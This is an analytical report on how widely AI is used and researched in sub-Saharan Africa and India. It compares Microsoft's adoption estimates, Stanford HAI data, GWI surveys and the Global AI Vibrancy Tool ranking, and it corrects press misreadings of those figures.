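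Stanford HAI lists Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria among the countries with new national AI strategies, and South Africa among those still preparing one. In April 2025 thousands of delegates met in Kigali for the first Global AI Summit on Africa, and in May the African Union declared AI a strategic priority. HAI warns that its data record what governments have published, not what they have carried out, and that many African countries still have no strategy.

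Private companies may supply computing power sooner. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies announced a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia to build what they called Africa's first "AI factory", a data center equipped for AI, starting in South Africa. Cassava is a private company whose founder, Strive Masiyiwa, is Zimbabwean, though HAI's timeline credits the deal to Zimbabwe. University researchers will benefit only if they can afford the prices or someone subsidizes their use.

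### AI use: sixteen estimates for 41 countries

Microsoft's January and May 2026 editions list figures for 41 economies in sub-Saharan Africa, but only 12 have their own estimate. The other 29 share four regional averages, which are the last four rows in the table.

| Country or group | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 19.3% | 21.1% | 23.1% |
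| Namibia | 13.0% | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Gabon | 12.3% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Senegal | 12.4% | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| Kenya | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Rwanda | 6.0% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique | 8.9% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 12 West African countries, including Nigeria and Ghana | 8.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Five Central African countries, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 7.0% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
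| Eight East African countries, including Ethiopia and Tanzania | 6.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% |

The region's four most populous countries, Nigeria, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, are in these groups. About four fifths of the region's people live in countries without a separate Microsoft estimate.

Nigeria has more than 230 million people, so Misra and colleagues must have grouped it with other countries because it had too little traffic in Microsoft's data, not because of its population. That is surprising, because Gambia, with fewer than 3 million people, has its own estimate. The paper doesn't give the traffic threshold or explain how Gambia met it when Nigeria didn't.

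Journalists nevertheless quote the averages as national results. TechCentral, a South African technology site, writes that "Nigeria sits at 10.1%" and that Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia are below 8%. The 10.1% is an average for twelve countries, which places Nigeria level with Niger without giving information about either one. The figures for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia are also a single estimate, repeated for each country.

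The West African average of 9.3% is probably closer to Nigeria's true rate than to its neighbors', because Nigeria has nearly 60% of the group's people. If the average is weighted by population and the other eleven countries were at 5% in the second half of 2025, Nigeria would have been at about 12%. If they were at 12%, Nigeria would have been at about 7%. Niger and Mali have little influence on the average, so their rates could be much further from it.

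#### South Africa

South Africa's 23.1% is by far the highest estimate in the region. South Africa was also the only African country above 20% at the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Africa’s AI moment will be decided by depth, not novelty*. Income doesn't explain the lead, since South Africa's GDP per capita, about $6,000, is below that of Botswana and Gabon, where use is around 15%. South Africa does have larger finance, media and business service industries, whose employees have more reason to use AI and more computers to use it on.

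Press reports have also misstated this result. AI use in South Africa rose by two percentage points in early 2026, or about 9%, but IT-Online reports a rise of 2%. The country ranks 46th of 147 in Microsoft's table, which is in the top third, but Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent* places it in the bottom third.

Microsoft attributes low AI use in the Global South to poor electricity, connections and skills, but Reframed points out that 79.6% of South Africans are online, above the world average of 73.8%, and that mobile speeds rose by 27% in a year. South African internet users spend nearly nine and a half hours a day online. The article concludes that AI tools have to compete with WhatsApp, TikTok and YouTube for their time, and treats the 56-point gap between internet access and AI use as a sign that the country is lagging.

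But every country has such a gap. Dividing AI use by internet access gives about 29% for South Africa, almost the same as the 30.5% for the Global North. South Africans who are online therefore seem to use AI about as much as people online in rich countries. This rough match gives little reason to think that social media habits are limiting AI use in South Africa.

Rwanda hosted both ICLR and the Global AI Summit on Africa, and its government is among the continent's most active promoters of technology. Yet Microsoft puts AI use there at 7.2%, one of the lowest estimates in the world. Conferences and policy can support a small group of specialists without leading most people to use AI.

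### Kenya: 97.5% or 8.7%

Estimates of AI use in Kenya range from one of the lowest rates in the world to the highest. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, contrasts Microsoft's figure of 8.7% with a survey by the market research firm GWI, in which 97.5% of online adults had used an AI tool in the past month. The survey appears in a report by DataReportal, which compiles digital statistics. It puts Kenya ahead of the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia.

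Reframed explains that GWI and Microsoft count different things. GWI's definition covers ChatGPT, the AI summaries at the top of Google searches, and AI features that run in the background of programs such as Canva and Microsoft Office. Microsoft counts visits to standalone generative AI tools. Anyone who regularly searches the web could therefore qualify as an AI user under GWI's definition but not under Microsoft's.

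The two percentages also describe different groups, since GWI's covers only online adults. Misra and colleagues' figures imply that about 36% of Kenyans have internet access. If so, 97.5% of online adults corresponds to only about 35% of the population. The same conversion applies to GWI's world average of 81.2%.

| | Kenya | World |
|---|---|---|
| GWI, share of online adults | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Share of people online | 36% | 73.8% |
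| GWI, approximate share of all people | 35% | 60% |
| Microsoft, share of working-age people | 8.7% | 17.8% |
| GWI's share of all people ÷ Microsoft's share | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Before this adjustment, GWI's figure for Kenya is 11 times Microsoft's. Afterward it is about four times as high, not far from the worldwide ratio. Low internet access therefore explains much of the apparent contradiction, and most of the rest comes from comparing a broad survey question with a narrow count of websites. The adjustment also moves Kenya from above the world average to well below it, so the survey is not evidence that Kenyans as a whole use AI more than other people.

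The adjustment is rough because it ignores age differences in internet access and because estimates of access in Kenya vary. Online surveys also tend to reach people who are more urban, better educated and more active online than the average internet user. That bias is likely to be stronger in Kenya than in Norway, where nearly everyone is online.

Microsoft's figure is probably too low, because most Kenyans go online by phone, where its data are weakest. Its list of tools includes Meta AI's website but not the same assistant inside WhatsApp. WhatsApp is among the most popular apps in Kenya, so the figure could leave out many users.

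Reframed calls Kenya's 8.7% the lowest of any significant African economy. Microsoft's table lists Ethiopia lower, at 7.6%, but that figure is the East African average rather than an estimate specific to Ethiopia. Kenya has its own estimate, which is part of why it looks worse than its neighbors.

Microsoft's estimate would differ from any survey of online Nigerians for the same reasons. About 39% of people in Nigeria have internet access, according to figures used by Misra and colleagues, so a survey in which 80% of online adults used AI would imply a rate of about 31% for the whole population. That would still be three times Microsoft's 10.1%, though Microsoft's figure doesn't measure Nigeria separately. A household survey that included people without internet access and asked about specific tools would provide better evidence than either kind of figure. Business & Financial Times' *What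 the World Bank AI report means for Africa* (2026) describes the World Bank's new flagship report, released nearly four years after ChatGPT, as the institution's first detailed assessment of how people, businesses and governments in poor countries use AI.

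## India: many researchers and users, low shares per person

India has more people than all of sub-Saharan Africa and publishes about nine times as many AI papers. It ranks among the world's leading AI countries by totals, but far behind rich countries per person.

### Totals and rates

Stanford HAI attributes 7.55% of AI papers from 2024 to India and 7.29% to the United States. India's lead means little because more than a third of the papers have no known country. Counting only papers in English also favors India, where universities mostly do research in English.

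India has the second-largest number of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, which exclude China. In 2025 it ranked fourth in newly funded AI companies and sixth in private AI investment, according to Stanford HAI. But India received only 0.4% of the AI patents granted in 2024, contributed to 4 of that year's 100 most-cited papers, and isn't among the seven sources of notable models in 2025.

The table compares India's totals with those of the United States. The last column adjusts for population, using 1.45 billion people in India and 340 million in the United States. A value of 4 means the United States has four times as many per person. The row for AI users adjusts for the working-age population instead.

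| Measure | India | United States | US rate ÷ Indian rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users, second half of 2025 | 157 million | 62 million | 1.8 |
| AI papers, 2024 | 19,500 | 18,800 | 4.1 |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 50,460 | 220,520 | 19 |
| GitHub AI projects with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 10,700 | 65,600 | 26 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 4 | 46 | 49 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 108 | 1,953 | 77 |
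| AI patents granted, 2024 | 530 | 15,920 | 130 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $285.9 billion | 300 |

America's GDP per capita is more than 30 times India's. The gaps in AI use, papers, researchers and GitHub projects are smaller than this income gap, so India does more in these areas than its income would suggest. The gaps in top-cited papers, start-ups, patents and investment are larger than the income gap.

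India's second place in researchers also depends on including people without a PhD. Only 18.5% of the Indian authors and inventors have one, compared with 42% in the United States and 51% in the United Kingdom. If only people with a PhD were counted, the United States would have about 92,600, the United Kingdom 17,600, Germany 12,500, Canada 11,500 and India 9,300, putting India fifth. A PhD isn't necessary for useful work on AI, but many of the most-cited papers come from universities, where it is the normal qualification.

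India's 5.2% share of AI projects on GitHub is based only on the roughly 207,000 with at least 10 stars, which users give to projects they like. GitHub has about 5.6 million AI projects, most of them personal or experimental. Indian projects have received about 3.6% of the stars in HAI's chart, and American projects 43%.

Patent law may explain part of India's very low patent share. India's Patents Act excludes algorithms and computer programs "per se", so software is harder to patent there. Many Indian engineers also work for foreign companies, which may file for patents in other countries.

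### More users than the United States

Microsoft estimates that 15.7% of working-age people in India used AI in the second half of 2025, up from 14.2% in the first half. India ranks 64th, 40 places below the United States. But India has about a billion people aged 15 to 64, and the United States has about 220 million:

India: 15.7% × 1,000 million = 157 million users

United States: 28.3% × 220 million = 62 million users

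On these estimates, India has about two and a half times as many AI users as the United States, which would need an adoption rate of about 71% to match India's total. India's adoption rate rose 1.4 percentage points in late 2025, adding about 14 million users, while a rise of 2.1 points in the United States added fewer than 5 million.

By Microsoft's figures, India has about as many users as China, which has about 160 million by the same calculation. China's true number is probably much higher, because Microsoft doesn't track Doubao. India's estimate is uncertain too, since most Indians go online by phone. An error of two percentage points in India's rate would change its total by 20 million people, but India would still have more users than the United States unless its rate were about 6% or lower.

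The total number of users matters most to a company looking for customers, but the share of people who use AI is a better guide to whether ordinary people benefit from it. India compares less favorably by share. About 840 million working-age Indians did not use AI in late 2025, compared with about 160 million working-age Americans.

### Countries with similar incomes

India's low rank in adoption partly reflects its low income. The table compares India with other Asian and African countries for which Microsoft gives separate estimates, with GDP per capita rounded to the nearest $500.

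| Country | GDP per capita | AI User Share, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | $1,500 | 10.3% |
| Nepal | $1,500 | 13.0% |
| Kenya | $2,000 | 8.1% |
| Bangladesh | $2,500 | 7.1% |
| India | $2,500 | 15.7% |
| Egypt | $3,500 | 13.4% |
| Philippines | $4,000 | 18.3% |
| Vietnam | $4,500 | 23.5% |
| Indonesia | $5,000 | 12.7% |

India's rate is above the trend for its income. It is more than twice that of Bangladesh, which has nearly the same income, and higher than those of Egypt and Indonesia, which are richer. It is also close to the world average of 16.3%, although India's GDP per capita is about a fifth of the world's.

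India's large software and outsourcing industry probably raises its rate of AI use, because programmers are among the heaviest users of AI. But Vietnam's rate is 1.5 times India's, while its income per person is less than twice India's, so income alone doesn't explain why India doesn't rank higher.

### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Indian politicians and journalists often cite a different Stanford ranking, in which India is third. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ranking combines many measures of a country's AI activity into one score. The 2024 version covered 36 countries and used 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars", such as research, the economy, education and infrastructure.

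The calculation first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

Indicator score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

A pillar's score is the weighted average of its indicators, and a country's final score is the weighted average of its pillars. Four senior members of the AI Index team separately chose each weight on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median of their choices. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them less weight because few countries have good data on them.

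The weights can decide a country's rank. Suppose country A scores 20 for research and 60 for the economy, while country B scores 40 and 30. If research has a weight of 10 and the economy 5, B leads 36.7 to 33.3. If the weights are swapped, A leads 46.7 to 33.3. Visitors to the website can change the weights with sliders, so "third in the world" refers to the ranking under the team's default weights.

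The 0-to-100 scale also has a large effect on the ranking. The United States is so far ahead in private investment that every other country scores close to zero. With the 2025 figures, and assuming a lowest value near zero, China would score 4.3, the United Kingdom 2.1 and India 1.4. These differences are too small to affect the ranking much, so indicators on which countries are more evenly spread, such as the share of workers with AI skills, matter far more.

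India's ranking benefits from the measures of AI skills penetration and AI hiring, which are both ratios based on LinkedIn data. The Free Press Journal, an Indian daily, reported shortly before India hosted an international AI summit in February 2026 that the country led the ranking in both. India came second in economic competitiveness, behind the United States. The economy pillar had ten indicators in the 2024 version. If all ten had equal weight, first place in skills and hiring would add 20 points to a country's economy score, while India's private investment would add 0.14.

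LinkedIn's members are also a poor sample of India. Few of them are farmers, though agriculture employs more than two in five Indian workers. Stanford HAI reports that 1.01% of Indian members had AI skills or jobs in 2025, which places India 12th, ahead of Canada. That share has grown by 120% since 2019, almost the fastest rise of any country. But India has lost its lead in AI hiring, which grew only 4.4% faster than hiring in general in 2025, compared with 31.7% faster in Indonesia.

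The tool's default ranking uses totals, which helps India. Visitors can switch to figures per person, where Singapore does particularly well. When a country has no data for an indicator, the tool fills in the median of all countries. It may do this for India's AI job postings, because Lightcast's chart of job postings in the AI Index doesn't include India.

None of the 42 indicators measures how many people use AI. Fattorini and colleagues considered adding the share of businesses that use AI but found surveys covered too few countries. India can therefore be third in this ranking and 64th in Microsoft's.

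#### India's latest rank

India ranks third, with a score of 21.59, in the latest edition of Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, according to AI Spectrum India, a site on the country's AI industry. Stanford published the edition on 24 November 2025, with data through 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*). AI Spectrum India extends them to 2025, and The Free Press Journal calls the result the 2026 index, but the ranking is about a year older than the adoption figures.

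AI Spectrum India also reports that India rose from seventh place. But Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024) lists India fourth in the previous edition, behind the United Kingdom. Both could be right if Stanford recalculated the earlier year's ranking after changing the indicators for 2025. In that case, much of the apparent rise depends on which indicators the tool uses.

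India is also clearly well behind the leaders, despite ranking third with a score of 21.59. In the previous edition, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the third-placed United Kingdom 27.21, though the indicators have changed since, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with India's. Mathrubhumi, a Kerala newspaper, makes a fairer case for India's achievement by pointing out that no other lower-middle-income country ranks so high.

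### Indian coverage since April 2026

After the AI Index came out in April, Indian outlets continued to cite favorable rankings from several sources. Rediff's *India Emerges As A Leader In Digital Economy And AI* (2026) ranks the country fourth in AI performance. *India Top AI-Ready Nation, Least Concentrated Equity Market* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that the bank J.P. Morgan ranks India third in AI readiness. J.P. Morgan calls the United States the "most vibrant and prepared" country, which suggests the bank may have used Stanford's tool. If so, its ranking isn't independent support. ANI also says that India remains far behind the United States and China in AI capabilities.

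Rediff's *Why India Is Set To Spearhead Global AI Deployment* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Jay Parikh, who argues that the next phase of AI will depend on who can deploy it at scale rather than who builds the best models. He cites a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 40% of Indian respondents report significant or full use of AI, the highest of 15 countries and well above the average of 28%. He also says Indian developers have made 7.5 million contributions to open-source AI projects. The article's key points do not include Microsoft's own estimate that 15.7% of Indians use AI. Microsoft has a stake in India's success because it pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there in December 2025.

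In August, The Hitavada's *India advances to global AIpower status* (2026) relayed a report from the Emirati newspaper Gulf Today that 87% of Indian enterprises have adopted AI. That is about the same as the 88% in the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI uses, both for the world and for the group of developing markets that includes India. Such surveys miss most of the workforce, because few Indians work for large companies.

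At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, before the new Index appeared, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited Stanford's ranking to argue that India belongs in the first tier of AI powers. The ranking supports this claim for the size of India's AI workforce, but not for investment or models.

More critical accounts appeared in the autumn. Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China* (2026), which covers an index by the consulting firm BCG, names Japan and South Korea in its headline as the leading AI-ready economies after the US and China. The article describes India's challenge as using AI to raise productivity across the economy while preparing workers for changing jobs. In November, the Hindi daily Jagran argued in *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (2026) that India has failed to keep its AI scientists and is falling behind in research as a result.

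### Researchers who leave

The Index supports Jagran's claim that India loses talent. India had the largest net outflow of AI authors and inventors of the 21 countries in Zeki's data for 2025, at 16.9. If this is a monthly average, as the American figures appear to be, India lost about 200 people that year, or 0.4% of its total. LinkedIn data also show more AI workers leaving India than arriving, but the size of that loss is unclear because HAI's two charts of the data give different values for the same countries.

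Earlier losses were probably larger, since the scale of HAI's chart for India extends to −350. Even so, emigration can't explain most of the per-person gap with the United States. If India had lost 350 people every month for ten years and all 42,000 returned, it would have about 6 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants instead of 3.5, compared with 65 in the United States.

However, Zeki's data may miss the most important group, students who emigrate before publishing their first paper. A student who leaves Delhi for a doctorate in California, for example, is counted as an American researcher, so the data don't show a loss for India. People who win places at leading foreign universities are also more likely than most to write highly cited papers. Emigration may therefore explain more of India's small share of the top 100 papers than of its low number of researchers.

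### Shared computers

Better access to computing power could give researchers a reason to stay. The IndiaAI Mission, a government program approved in 2024, has a budget of 103.72 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion. The Hitavada reports that the program offers shared facilities with more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The aim is to keep computing power from being concentrated in a few companies.

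India's shared pool of GPUs could make a large difference to a university group or a small start-up, because a few dozen GPUs are enough for many research projects. But Stanford HAI puts global AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. If every GPU in the Indian pool matched an H100, the pool would hold about 0.2% of that capacity, for a country with nearly 18% of the world's people. The program's budget comes to less than a dollar per inhabitant.

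The program can't have had much effect on the paper counts in the Index, which end in 2024. Later editions will be a better test, though more papers would be weak evidence of success, since India already publishes many. An increase in highly cited papers or notable models would be stronger evidence.

### Languages

India's constitution lists 22 languages, and the country has hundreds of others. In the 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking English. That is still well over 100 million people, enough to support a large research community and software industry. The rest need AI that works in their own language. This could help explain why India does better in papers and programming than in the share of its people who use AI.

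Leading models handle Hindi much better than they did in 2023, but they have less online text to learn from in smaller languages. Voice features also matter because many Indians who own a phone have difficulty reading or typing. The government has supported the translation platform Bhashini since 2022, and in 2025 it chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model with computing power from the IndiaAI Mission.

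Language can't be the whole explanation, because people in Vietnam also mostly use a language other than English, yet AI use is higher there. Microsoft publishes only a national average for India, and a breakdown of users by language and state would show more.

### Free subscriptions

Price has become less of a barrier in India because AI companies have given away paid plans to attract users. In July 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, offered a free year to customers of the phone company Airtel. In October, Google offered 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan to customers of Jio, Airtel's rival. In November, OpenAI began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper subscription.

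These offers had little visible effect on India's adoption rate in 2025. The rate grew by about 10% between the two halves of the year, compared with 8% worldwide and 11% in Vietnam. Google's and OpenAI's offers covered only about the last two months of the year. They may also have added few users, because ChatGPT and Gemini already had free versions. A free upgrade mainly gives existing users higher limits and better models, so it could greatly increase how much they use AI without changing the AI User Share.

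The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go were due to end in November 2026. Users who don't want to pay can return to the basic version and will still count as AI users, so the number who pay will be a better measure of how much Indians value the tools.
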